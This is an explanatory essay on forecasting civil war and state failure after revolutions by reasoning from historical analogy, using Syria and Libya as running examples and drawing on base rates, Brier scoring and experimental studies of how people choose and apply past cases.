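# Forecasting violence after a revolution: how well reasoning from historical analogy performs

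## What does it mean to forecast violence after a revolution from past cases?

Forecasting from past cases means estimating what will happen in one country from what happened earlier in others. Governments and research institutes do it whenever a ruler falls, because nobody can yet observe whether civil war will come, the state will hold together or jihadists will gain ground. In December 2024, for example, President Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Moscow after a rebel offensive of less than a fortnight. Within days British politicians were talking about Libya, where rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and rival armed groups then divided the country. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that nobody wanted Syria to become like Libya, "fractured and vulnerable to different terrorist groups" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 9th December 2024*, 2024). Chatham House's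 *Syria’s challenges are even greater than those Libya faced in 2011* (2024) argued that Syria had the harder task, but that there were too many possible outcomes for a confident prediction. Singh (2024), in *Syria won't become flourishing democracy overnight*, expected Syria to avoid the fate of both Libya and Iraq.

In these comparisons, Syria is the target case, the present situation whose outcome is in question. Libya is the source case, the past event people compare it to. A historical analogy is the inference that the target case will turn out like the source case because the two are alike in other respects. Much of the difficulty with the method comes from a gap in this definition, which does not specify how alike the cases must be or in which respects.

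### Revolutions, coups and imposed regime changes

Scholars disagree about how much has to change before an upheaval counts as a revolution. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, treats it as regime change from below by a mobilized mass of people. He also gives the sociologist Theda Skocpol's narrower definition of social revolutions, which must quickly transform both the state and the class structure. People who build datasets need a rule that coders can apply, and Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev (2024), in *Codebook for Revolutions Dataset*, include attempts by at least 1,000 people to overthrow or replace a government by non-institutional means. They list 228 episodes, including borderline cases, in 103 countries between 2000 and 2024. Episodes count even if they were peaceful, like Armenia's 2018 uprising, or failed, like the 2020 uprising in Belarus. Only the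 episodes in which the ruler fell are useful for forecasting the aftermath.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal move against the chief executive by soldiers or other members of the state elite, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, quoted in *Article Review 26* (Peceny, 2014), define foreign-imposed regime change as one government removing the effective leader of another state by force or coercion while that state stays formally sovereign. They found 107 cases, from Austria's intervention in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1821 to Iraq in 2003.

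The categories overlap. Powell and Thyne count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister as a coup because Iranians carried it out, even though it probably would not have happened without the CIA, but Downes and Monten count it as foreign-imposed. Sometimes crowds begin a revolution and officers finish it with a coup that grants many of the crowd's demands, which Ustyuzhanin and colleagues code separately as a "coupvolution". Libya is also hard to classify. Libyans rose against Gaddafi, yet a review of Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, groups Libya with Afghanistan and Iraq as a project of the United States and its allies. Whether analysts classify Libya as a revolution or a foreign intervention affects which countries they compare it with.

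### Civil war, state failure and jihadist expansion

Definitions of civil war differ over how many people must die, over what period, and who must be fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict when fighting between a government and an organized opponent, over who governs or over territory, kills at least 25 people in battle in a calendar year, and a war when it kills at least 1,000 (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*). Uppsala University counted only 13 conflicts worldwide that reached the higher level in 2025, the most since 1992, including the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Correlates of War project, which is older, requires 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months and the participation of the national government (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). The Political Instability Task Force, an American research project, requires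 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, with more than 100 in at least one year, and includes deaths from riots and government repression (Marshall, Gurr and Harff 2019, *State Failure Problem Set*).

Whether a conflict counts as a war can depend on the rule used. If a rebellion by several thousand fighters killed 300 people a year in battle for four years, Marshall and colleagues would call it a war, because the total is 1,200. It would not be one under the Correlates of War rule, because no twelve-month period comes near 1,000 deaths, and UCDP would record four years of minor armed conflict. Counting deaths by calendar year can also affect whether a conflict is included. In Pettersson's example, a conflict that kills 30 people between June and September counts, but the same 30 deaths spread from November to February may fall short of the threshold in both years.

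Whether violence counts as civil war also depends on who fights. UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, even if they control little else. It calls fighting between two militias a "non-state conflict", and the deliberate killing of civilians by an army or an organized group "one-sided violence". The usual datasets count neither as civil war. A forecast of "no civil war" could therefore be counted as correct even if the country suffered massacres and militia battles after its ruler fell.

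Forecasters usually ask about onset, meaning the start of a new armed conflict after a period of peace whose length each dataset sets. This can be misleading for a country like Syria. Pettersson counts a new episode only when a conflict restarts after at least one inactive year, and treats all armed challenges to a country's central government as one conflict. A rebellion against Syria's new rulers in 2025 that passed 25 deaths would thus have continued the old conflict over who governs the country. A forecast of onset and a forecast of fighting could therefore be scored differently on the same events.

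State failure has an even wider range of meanings. Marshall and colleagues use the term for revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides or political mass murders, and what they call adverse regime changes. They include revolutionary change itself in the last category because, they argue, central authority must collapse before a new regime can replace it. Under that usage, the rate of state failure after successful revolutions would be close to 100 percent by definition, so forecasting it would be uninformative. Their narrower notion, the collapse of central authority, is the useful one. It applies when a government cannot provide basic services and security to at least half of its population and territory, which excludes a revolution that installs a functioning government within weeks.

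There is no agreed threshold for jihadist expansion, so a forecaster has to specify whether it means that a jihadist group holds territory, mounts an insurgency, or takes power. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues count the Islamic State's insurgency as a failed revolutionary episode and the Taliban's as a successful one, so in their data a jihadist takeover can be the revolution whose aftermath someone wants to forecast. In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group whose offensive began Assad's collapse, was on Britain's list of banned terrorist organizations as an alias of al-Qaeda, and its commander, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became the country's de facto leader. A forecaster who accepted that listing had to conclude that jihadists had already taken power, while one who believed the group had changed would have waited to see whether others, such as the Islamic State, expanded.

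### How an analogy produces a prediction

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, divides reasoning by analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. In retrieval, something about the case at hand (the target) reminds the reasoner of a case they already know (the source). In mapping, the reasoner matches the parts of the two cases by the roles they play: Gaddafi with Assad, Libya's brigades with Syria's factions, and Libya's foreign patrons with Syria's. Anything the reasoner knows about the source but not yet about the target, such as how things ended, becomes a candidate inference. In evaluation, the reasoner checks whether this inference contradicts what they already know about the target.

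Chatham House went through these steps with some care when comparing Syria with Libya, and found the closest match in their armed groups. Libya failed to bring its armed groups under the defence and interior ministries. They formally joined the state but kept their own chains of command, and came to control the institutions meant to oversee them. Sharaa had announced that he would disband Syria's factions and put their fighters under a defence ministry, and Libya's experience suggested that this would be hard and might itself set off fighting. The two countries differed in other ways. Libya's rival authorities all depended on the same oil and gas installations, which gave them some reason to cooperate, while Syria had no such shared asset. Gaddafi fell after less than a year of war, with much of Libya's infrastructure intact, whereas Assad fell after more than a decade of war and over 600,000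 deaths.

Features of this kind are relevant to the outcome because they are part of a causal explanation. Others are surface similarities, such as that both countries are Arab, both had a dictator for decades, and both dictators lost to rebels. In the Commons debate, as Parallel Parliament records, the Northern Irish MP Sammy Wilson inferred from Iraq and Libya that a dictator's swift fall leads to a dysfunctional state. His inference rests on a single shared feature, and Czechoslovakia's communist rulers also fell swiftly, in 1989, with no civil war afterwards. Lammy's version, also in Parallel Parliament, at least included a mechanism, in which the dictator leaves a vacuum, groups turn on one another along sectarian lines, and terrorists find a haven in the disorder. A forecaster can check each of these steps against the target case, for example by finding out whether there was a vacuum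 in Damascus or the rebels kept the ministries running.

In experiments, people are fairly good at following such relations once they have two cases in front of them. Gentner and Markman (2005), in *Defining Structural Similarity*, gave 64 students two short stories, one in which Freddy chases Fido and one in which Rover runs from Bobby. Sixty students paired Freddy with Bobby because both are pursuers, although Freddy and Rover are the grammatical subjects. Most of those 60 then used the first story to predict something about the second, while none of the four who followed the grammar did. People find it harder to retrieve a good source case from memory. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which people had to make a persuasive case about a new situation and could draw on popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared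 with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. Neither experiment involved politics, so they don't show how well such comparisons predict wars.

Even a match in causal structure does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Chatham House and Singh both considered the outside powers with interests in Syria. Chatham House judged that foreign backers in Libya had strengthened rival factions and frustrated elections, while Singh expected interest groups inside and outside Syria to check one another and keep the country from collapse. They disagreed about what foreign involvement causes, and listing more similarities between Syria and Libya would not have resolved that disagreement.

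### Counting outcomes in a class of cases

A forecaster can count outcomes across many past cases instead of looking for the one that Syria most resembles. The forecaster states a rule that selects a set of past cases, called a reference class, and records how many of them had the outcome within a fixed number of years after the ruler's fall, called the observation window. The share that did is the base rate. In an invented example, if a class held 40 fallen rulers and civil war began within five years in 12 of those countries, the base rate would be 30 percent. Starting from the base rate, before looking at the details of the target case, is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from those details, such as Sharaa's plans, the Kurdish forces and the state of the oil fields.

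An analogy with one country amounts to a reference class with a single member, so its base rate can only be zero or 100 percent. A comparison with Libya alone therefore gives no sensible probability, however apt it is. It can suggest how a war might start, which a count of cases cannot do by itself. A forecaster can combine the two by starting from the base rate and using the causal story to adjust it up or down, though how far to adjust is a judgment.

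Counting past cases also has a weakness, because the result depends on which cases are included. Peceny raised this objection to Downes and Monten's finding that foreign-imposed regime change rarely leads to democracy. They counted only cases in which the intervening state removed the incumbent leader. This excluded El Salvador in the 1980s, where Washington pressed an allied government to liberalize, and Bosnia, where foreign intervention helped to settle a civil war. In Peceny's view, these omissions made intervention look less successful than it was, while leaving out failed attempts at overthrow made it look more successful. He could not tell what the result of a broader count would be. That dispute was about democracy, but the same objection applies to counts of civil wars. A forecaster for Syria would have to decide whether to count all revolutions, only armed ones, or only those in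 countries already at war.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast, whatever method produced it. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives civil war a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if war comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

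Squaring the error rewards analysts for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of war is p and the analyst states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. If the true chance is 70 percent, an analyst who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 95 percent, perhaps to sound decisive, can expect about 0.27.

That holds on average but can fail badly in any one case. If war does come, the 95 percent forecast scores 0.0025 and beats the 70 percent forecast, even though 70 percent was correct. The war would also be only weak evidence for the bolder forecast, which made it 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely as the cautious one did. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of zero or 100 percent, because every other probability allows for both results. Peace in Syria therefore did not show that a 70 percent forecast of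 civil war was wrong, and war would not have shown that it was right.

Judging an analyst's probabilities takes many forecasts. An analyst is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability should occur. Even if a perfectly calibrated analyst makes ten independent forecasts of 70 percent, there is about a 15 percent chance that five or fewer of the events will happen. Good calibration also doesn't show that an analyst can distinguish riskier cases from safer ones. In the invented class above, an analyst who gave all 40 countries the base rate of 30 percent would be well calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21, but would not have identified the 12 that were heading for war.

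## How do people choose which past event to compare with?

A forecast drawn from a single past event depends heavily on which event the forecaster chooses. An analyst who compares Syria with Libya will expect militias and rival governments, while one who compares it with Czechoslovakia in 1989 will expect elections. Usually one or two events come to mind immediately, and few people search through all the possible events for the closest match. Political scientists and psychologists have studied which events come to mind and why.

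### The events leaders reach for

The historian Ernest May examined the habit in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American foreign policy from peace planning during the Second World War to Vietnam. According to History News Network's *History and Military Policy*, May thought that policymakers naturally look to the past for answers but "ordinarily use history badly", above all by treating a new war like the previous one.

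People often choose a failure they want to avoid repeating, as Levy (2009) observes in *Learning and foreign policy*. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Levy notes that Harry Truman invoked its lessons over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy over Cuba. Those crises had little in common. Korea began with an invasion, Suez with the nationalization of a canal and Cuba with the secret delivery of nuclear missiles.

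The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in his 1976 book on misperception in international politics that people learn most from what they experienced firsthand, especially early in adult life, and from events that had large consequences for them or their country. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), people form their sense of how international politics works from their formative adult experience and from the most recent event that seems similar. A forecaster who reasons this way has a reference class of two cases, which depend on when they were born and what has been in the news. For example, someone aged 50 when Assad fell was in their late twenties when Iraq was invaded, but only about 15 when the Berlin Wall came down.

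Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, went on to ask what leaders do with an analogy once they have it. He used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to study how President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. *Analogies at War* identifies six diagnostic tasks. An analogy helps leaders to:

- define the situation they face;
- judge what is at stake;
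- find a policy that might deal with it;
- predict whether that policy will succeed;
- decide whether it is morally right;
- identify its dangers.

Johnson's advisers could use the Korean War of 1950–53 for all of these purposes. If Vietnam was like Korea, a communist North was the aggressor, and other countries would be next if it succeeded. American troops had saved South Korea, so sending them to Vietnam could work too, and it was right to defend the victim of an attack. The danger was that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in late 1950 when American forces neared its border.

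Prediction comes with the other five tasks, so an official who accepts the comparison as a description of the problem also accepts a forecast, perhaps without noticing. Khong's book gives an example from an attempted revolution. In 1989 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping saw the protests in Tiananmen Square as another Cultural Revolution and concluded that he had to suppress them. Deng had lost office during the Cultural Revolution, so it was the kind of event Jervis expected to dominate a leader's judgment.

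### Whether the analogy comes before the conclusion

People may instead choose an analogy to support a conclusion they have already reached. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says that political actors also "reason in reverse", invoking lessons to sell policies they favour for other reasons. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* similarly argues that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners. If so, an analogy shows what the speaker wants but is weak evidence about the target case.

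Much of the historical record is compatible with leaders using analogies either to reach decisions or to justify them. *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*, by Historians Against the War, reports that Munich figured prominently both in American decisions to intervene abroad during the Cold War and in the public reasons given for them. It argues that decades of Cold War rhetoric had made the analogy so familiar that it could supply an acceptable reason for the Gulf War of 1991, despite the reluctance to intervene that Vietnam had left. A familiar comparison is useful for persuading the public, whether or not it also persuaded the president.

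Public speeches cannot show whether analogies shape a leader's decisions or only help him justify them, since he would cite history in either case. Private records are better evidence. If analogies shape decisions, they would appear in those records before the leader commits to a policy, and in places where he had nobody to persuade. They would also explain details of the decision that his general aims left open, and a leader who stopped believing in the comparison would reconsider the policy. If leaders use analogies only to persuade, they would adopt them late, use them mostly in public, and switch between them without changing policy.

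Khong answers the sceptics with detailed evidence of how officials reasoned in private. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note that Johnson wrote to himself while deciding what to do: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to convince him. One note could be a passing thought, so Khong looks for analogies that officials used repeatedly in private over a long period.

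Khong's argument from detail concerns how Johnson intervened. In the air, the president could continue with occasional reprisals, start massive and continuous bombing, or increase the bombing by steps. On the ground, he could withdraw, carry on as before, send 100,000 troops, order heavy attacks by the Strategic Air Command, or call up the reserves and declare an emergency. He chose the stepped bombing and the 100,000 troops. Khong accepts that the wish to contain communism and protect American credibility can explain why Johnson intervened at all, but those aims fit the harsher options, which the military was pressing on him, at least as well. Khong argues that the Korean analogy explains the restraint, because the lesson of Korea was that intervention would work but too much force might bring in China.

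This is a good argument, but Johnson's choices also lay near the middle of each list, between the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted more force, and George Ball and Clark Clifford, who wanted to limit the war or leave it. A president trying to satisfy both sides might have made the same choices without thinking about Korea. Private remarks could also be meant to persuade, as when the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge likened staying out of Vietnam to Munich at a National Security Council meeting with the president in July 1965. Johnson's note to himself is harder to explain as persuasion. Munich and Korea probably affected how he saw the war, but the evidence cannot show how much difference they made.

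Suppose someone collects expert opinion about a country whose ruler has just fallen, and ten commentators mention Libya. If Libya led each of them to expect civil war, they are all relying on one case. If they already expected civil war and cited Libya to make the point vivid, the comparison adds nothing to what they believed. Either way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be. Some may not be forecasting at all, because a politician can warn of "another Libya" to prevent one.

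### What happens when experimenters supply the analogy

Experimenters can test whether an analogy shapes people's views, rather than the reverse, by assigning the analogy at random. *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981) reports an experiment in which 42 political science undergraduates recommended a response to a made-up international crisis. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall" and refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after Johnson's secretary of state, and refugees in small boats. These details had no bearing on whether intervention would succeed, but the students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist response.

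Similar cues also influenced professionals in their own field. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate hypothetical players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. These samples were small, and the students recommended a policy rather than estimating a probability.

Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested predictions about events that were still unfolding. In March 2015 they gave 132 students, mostly Belgian, a text that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich. The students then read a fake newspaper article that described the American approach to nuclear talks with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they divided 100 percent among three things Iran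 might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for military purposes, or give up its programme.

The researchers expected students to be gloomier when American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. The difference was not statistically significant across the whole sample. It appeared among students who reported knowing little about the news and Iran's programme, but the researchers had not predicted this and found it only by exploring the data. They therefore registered the prediction in advance and repeated the experiment with 392 people in Britain. There was again no overall effect, and the lesson's influence still depended on how much participants knew. Better-informed participants even tended to move in the opposite direction from the one the lesson suggested.

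In another experiment, 361 people, mostly Belgian and French, read about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the others that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State to be less successful. This result calls for some caution because the adjusted and unadjusted averages point in opposite directions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the adjusted averages in the text are −9.6 for the first group and −5.3 for the second, while the unadjusted averages in the table are −4.9 and −13.1.

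In the experiment closest to the subject of violence after a political rupture, 397 people read about Kosovo's 1991 independence referendum and the war that followed, then judged what would happen in Catalonia after its 2017 referendum. Half read that the push for independence had been the main trigger of the violence in Kosovo, and half read that it had played only a minor part. The two groups' expectations for Catalonia did not differ. Both versions connected the referendum with the war to some extent, so the researchers could not tell whether the analogy had no effect or had the same effect on both groups.

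The pooled effect across all four experiments, with 1,282 participants, was d = −0.08, which was not statistically significant. Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and the minus sign means that predictions moved the way the lesson implied. Among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average, the effect was −0.24. In the British experiment, where the standard deviation was about 39 points, an effect of that size would be about 9 points on the 200-point scale, equivalent to moving four to five percentage points from the good outcome to the bad one. The −0.24 estimate is shaky, because it was no longer clearly different from zero once the researchers allowed the true effect to vary between studies.

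Reading one short text about the past does little to change most people's predictions. Leaders and analysts are in a different position, since they may hear the same comparison daily for months and may have lived through the event. Ghilani and colleagues note that well-informed policymakers are known to rely on analogies, and suggest that people who know either very little or a great deal could rely on them most. They looked for this pattern in their own data and did not find it. In the experiment on air strikes, the size of the effect did not depend on how sound people thought the analogy was, so recognizing a bad comparison may not be enough to avoid its influence.

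### One event can support several comparisons

After people choose a past event, they still have to decide who in it corresponds to whom in the present. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) studied how people do this. In the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, they asked 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to assume that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and then to find the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United States and President George Bush.

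Many students knew too little to complete the task, and the main analysis covered only 42 of them. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with its wartime self, while 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight separated the leader from his country. Thus 81 percent gave a coherent answer, though they were split between two versions of the analogy. The choice also affected the rest of the comparison. Among students who matched the United States with its wartime self and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. None of those who had already matched the United States with Britain did so.

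Spellman and Holyoak then showed that they could push students from one answer to the other. They gave 76 students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases. Most students who read a history stressing Churchill and Britain gave the Churchill answer, and most who read one stressing Roosevelt and American supplies gave the Roosevelt answer. Histories written to make students pair Churchill with America, or Roosevelt with Britain, mostly failed. Among the 50 students who gave a single clear match for both Bush and the United States, 88 percent chose a leader and the country he led.

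The study did not ask for predictions, but the two answers suggest different ones, because Britain went to war over Poland in 1939, whereas the United States stayed out until Japan attacked it in 1941. Two analysts who agree that Syria is like Libya can also forecast different things, depending on which Libyan group they match with Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. An analyst who chooses the transitional council will expect a weak authority that armed groups soon push aside, while one who chooses the strongest of Libya's brigades will expect a force that can hold the capital but may have to fight its rivals for the rest of the country.

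### Remembered disasters and forgotten transitions

The events that come to mind most easily are often unusual ones, which can distort forecasts. In *The least likely of times*, a set of three experiments from 2005, some participants recalled any instance of a certain kind of event, while others recalled an atypical instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical events, but only the people who had been free to choose made extreme forecasts, apparently because they did not realize that their example was unusual. Participants were forecasting their own feelings about future events, not politics. If the result carries over, an analyst who thinks of Libya as an example of what happens when dictators fall will go further wrong than one who thinks of it as one of the worst examples.

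The wording of a question also affects what people remember. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which people judge the probability of an outcome by recalling experiences. Experiences that resemble the description of the outcome come to mind more easily, though other memories can interfere. The model explains why people tend to overestimate an unlikely event when something brings it to mind and neglect it otherwise. By this reasoning, "Will Syria become another Libya?" should produce a higher estimate of civil war than "What will Syria be like in five years?", even from the same person.

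A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Take the invented class of 40 fallen rulers again, with civil war in 12 of the countries, and suppose that an analyst remembers 80 percent of the wars but only 20 percent of the peaceful cases. The analyst will recall on average 9.6 wars and 5.6 peaceful transitions, and so will put the rate of civil war at 63 percent when it was really 30. In general,

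odds of war among remembered cases = true odds × (share of wars remembered ÷ share of peaceful cases remembered).

Here the true odds are 3 to 7 and the ratio of the recall rates is four, which gives odds of 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. An analyst who forecast 63 percent for every country in the class would have an average Brier score of about 0.32, worse than always answering 50 percent. The recall rates are invented, but the formula shows that the error depends on their ratio, so remembering more cases does not help if the ratio stays the same.

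Peaceful transitions are easy to forget because the absence of a civil war has no date to remember. Three that analysts seldom mention cover the main ways a ruler can fall. In Mongolia, demonstrations and a hunger strike led the communist leadership to resign in March 1990, and the country held its first multiparty election that July. In Paraguay, a general overthrew Alfredo Stroessner in February 1989, after more than 34 years of dictatorship. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh refused to accept that he had lost an election, and left in January 2017 only when neighbouring states sent troops across the border. None of these countries then had a civil war. They were not much like Syria, since none had just been through a long war and each still had a functioning state, so they are no better as analogies than Libya is. But they belong in any count of what happens after rulers fall.

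The past events that come to mind are sometimes hopeful ones. The 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe were as vivid as any war, and some observers of the 2011 Arab uprisings hoped for an Arab 1989. An analyst shaped by the fall of the Berlin Wall may be too optimistic for the same reason that one who served in Iraq may be too pessimistic.

### The case for expert analogy

Expertise may be a partial remedy, because experts notice different similarities from other people. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), for example, Britain's House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her drink. Most people would see no connection between this case and one about a car with a faulty wheel. A lawyer would see at once that the buyer in each case had no practical way to discover the defect, which is the similarity that matters.

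Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a comparison depends on a rule for which similarities matter. Sceptics say it would be better to state that rule and argue about it than to leave it unstated. But an expert doesn't have to think of the rule consciously, any more than a strong chess player has to recite principles before each move. Training can lead someone straight to a relevant case that a novice would never have considered. An expert on armed groups, for example, might pass over Libya and think of a less famous country where a rebel coalition tried to merge its factions into an army.

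That skill seems to be specific to a field, however, and there is little sign that anyone is good at analogies in general. A diplomat who knows Syria well has no special ability to judge whether it resembles Libya unless he also knows Libya. Experts may also need analogies less because they have other knowledge to draw on. This would fit the finding by Ghilani and colleagues that better-informed people relied less on the lesson presented to them.

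Lawyers have another advantage over people who forecast civil wars, which is more frequent and faster feedback. Courts hear many cases, and a judge tells the lawyer fairly soon whether the comparison was acceptable. An expert on revolutions sees few of them in a career and may wait years to find out how each one ends. One response is a method that forecasting researchers call structured analogies, in which experts list and rate several past cases and someone else derives the forecast.

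## How often have revolutions and imposed regime changes been followed by civil war?

Even experts who list several source cases choose them from memory. A reference class doesn't depend on what an expert remembers, and scholars have compiled several from past uprisings and foreign interventions. In these classes, the rates of civil war within ten years range from 28 percent after nonviolent campaigns to a little over 40 percent after violent campaigns and foreign-imposed regime changes. None of these is exactly the base rate a forecaster needs when a ruler has just fallen, and some are less reliable than they appear.

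### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The best-known figures for popular uprisings come from Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which estimates that a country has a 43 percent chance of civil war within ten years of a violent campaign, compared with 28 percent after a nonviolent one. The book's first chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, describes the data, which cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns tried to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The data exclude military coups.

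This list includes campaigns whether or not they succeeded. About one in four nonviolent campaigns failed completely, and only a little over one in four violent campaigns succeeded. Some successful campaigns, such as the East Timorese movement that ended Indonesian occupation, did not bring down a ruler. An analyst should therefore check whether war follows rebel victories as often as rebel defeats before applying the 43 percent to a country whose rebels have just won.

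The two groups of countries also differed before the campaigns ended. Chenoweth drew the violent campaigns mainly from existing lists of wars and insurgencies, including the Correlates of War list, and the nonviolent ones from histories of protest and experts' suggestions. Most countries in the violent group had just been through a war, while many in the nonviolent group had not. Wars often restart, so some of the 15-point gap would probably appear even if tactics made no difference. Chenoweth told the interviewer Terry Messman that nonviolent campaigns "tend to be associated with" less relapse into civil war, and described the explanation as speculation.

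Some nonviolent revolutions took place during a war. When crowds forced Ferdinand Marcos out of the Philippines in 1986, communist guerrillas had been fighting his government for years, and they went on to fight its successor. A count of new civil wars would not include that fighting.

The 2011 percentages may also need revision, and anyone quoting them should check the erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables that Chenoweth and Stephan issued in April 2026. The same month, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results and that others change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They challenged the claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often. They did not show that the civil war estimates are wrong, but their criticism is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the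 gap.

### Revolutions that brought down the ruler

A count limited to successful revolutions would be closer to what a forecaster needs. The political scientist Mark Beissinger has assembled one of the largest collections of revolutionary episodes, going back to 1900. Grinin and Grinin report that he counted an average of 2.44 new episodes a year from 1900 to 1949 and 2.80 from 1950 to 1984. Beissinger found that episodes began significantly more often after the Cold War than in either period.

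These counts measure how often revolutions begin, so they could provide the denominator for a rate of later civil war but not the rate itself. They also show that the kinds of revolution being counted have changed. *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (Laczó, 2022), an interview, argues that recent revolutions succeed more often but have more ambiguous consequences. Many are what it calls urban civic revolutions, in which large crowds gather in a city and the government falls quickly. A rate calculated over all cases since 1900 combines these with long rural insurgencies. Counting only recent urban cases would avoid this but leave an analyst with far fewer cases.

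The rate at which revolutions succeed does not show how often civil war followed, though the two are easily confused. *The incumbent, challenger, and population during revolution and civil war* (Hausken and Ncube, 2019) classified 87 revolutions between 1961 and 2011 by outcome. The incumbent lost power in 53 of them, a revolutionary success rate of 61 percent, kept it in 21 and entered a coalition in 13. Of the 53 incumbents who lost power, 46 had repressed the population and seven had provided it with adequate benefits.

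The classification also depended on judgments that the researchers reached by discussion. They coded the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 as a successful revolution because China replaced several of its leaders afterwards, although most people would say that the government crushed the protests and stayed in power. For Egypt in 2011, they named Field Marshal Tantawi as the challenger who replaced Hosni Mubarak, although he had been Mubarak's defence minister. Anyone using the 53 cases as a reference class would need to check each one first.

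Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, counted 98 counterrevolutions after 123 successful revolutions between 1900 and 2015. He defined a counterrevolution as an attempt to restore a version of the old regime by irregular means, such as a coup, invasion or rebellion. Almost half of the new governments never faced one, while some faced several. Only 22 attempts succeeded, equivalent to 18 percent of the revolutions. An attempt had about a 50 percent chance of success after a nonviolent revolution and a 10 percent chance after a very violent one.

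Clarke's explanation is that violent revolutions produce governments with loyal armies. Cubans overthrew a government in 1933 without an armed struggle, and a coup removed the fractious government that followed after 100 days in power. The government that Fidel Castro's rebels set up in 1959 defeated at least three attempts to overthrow it, including the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961.

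Violence therefore seems to make a revolution harder to reverse, even though Chenoweth and Stephan associate it with more civil war. The two findings are compatible, because a coup can restore the old regime in a day with few deaths, while a government strong enough to survive may have to fight for years. Levitsky and Way (2022) count twenty revolutionary autocracies since 1900, and report that 71 percent of such regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other authoritarian regimes. This durability is not a sign of peace, since Russia's revolutionaries won a civil war that killed millions and then ruled for about seven decades.

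Clarke's figures have changed over time. *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, Stanford FSI's account of a later talk, gives his total as 114 revolutions since 1900 and reports that counterrevolutions overthrew nearly one in three of the democratic ones. That is well above the 18 percent for revolutions of all kinds, so the choice of reference class matters more here than the exact number of revolutions counted.

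### Governments removed from outside

The evidence is more direct for foreign-imposed regime change. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) compiled cases of such changes, 120 between 1816 and 2008 according to Ray's review, and found that they make civil war more likely. Downes's 2011 essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 percent of states have a civil war within ten years of an imposed change.

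That figure should be compared with the usual risk of civil war. Kadivar, in *The Fantasy of Liberation by War*, summarizes Downes's research as showing that the probability of civil war often more than doubles within a decade. A rough calculation gives a larger difference. The political scientists Goran Peic and Dan Reiter list eight civil wars that began between 2000 and 2004. Across about 160 countries, that is 1 percent per country per year, or roughly 10 percent over ten years. Two of the eight, in Afghanistan and Iraq, began soon after American-led invasions. But the calculation is based on only five years and gives Norway and Sudan the same risk, so it shows only the rough size of the difference.

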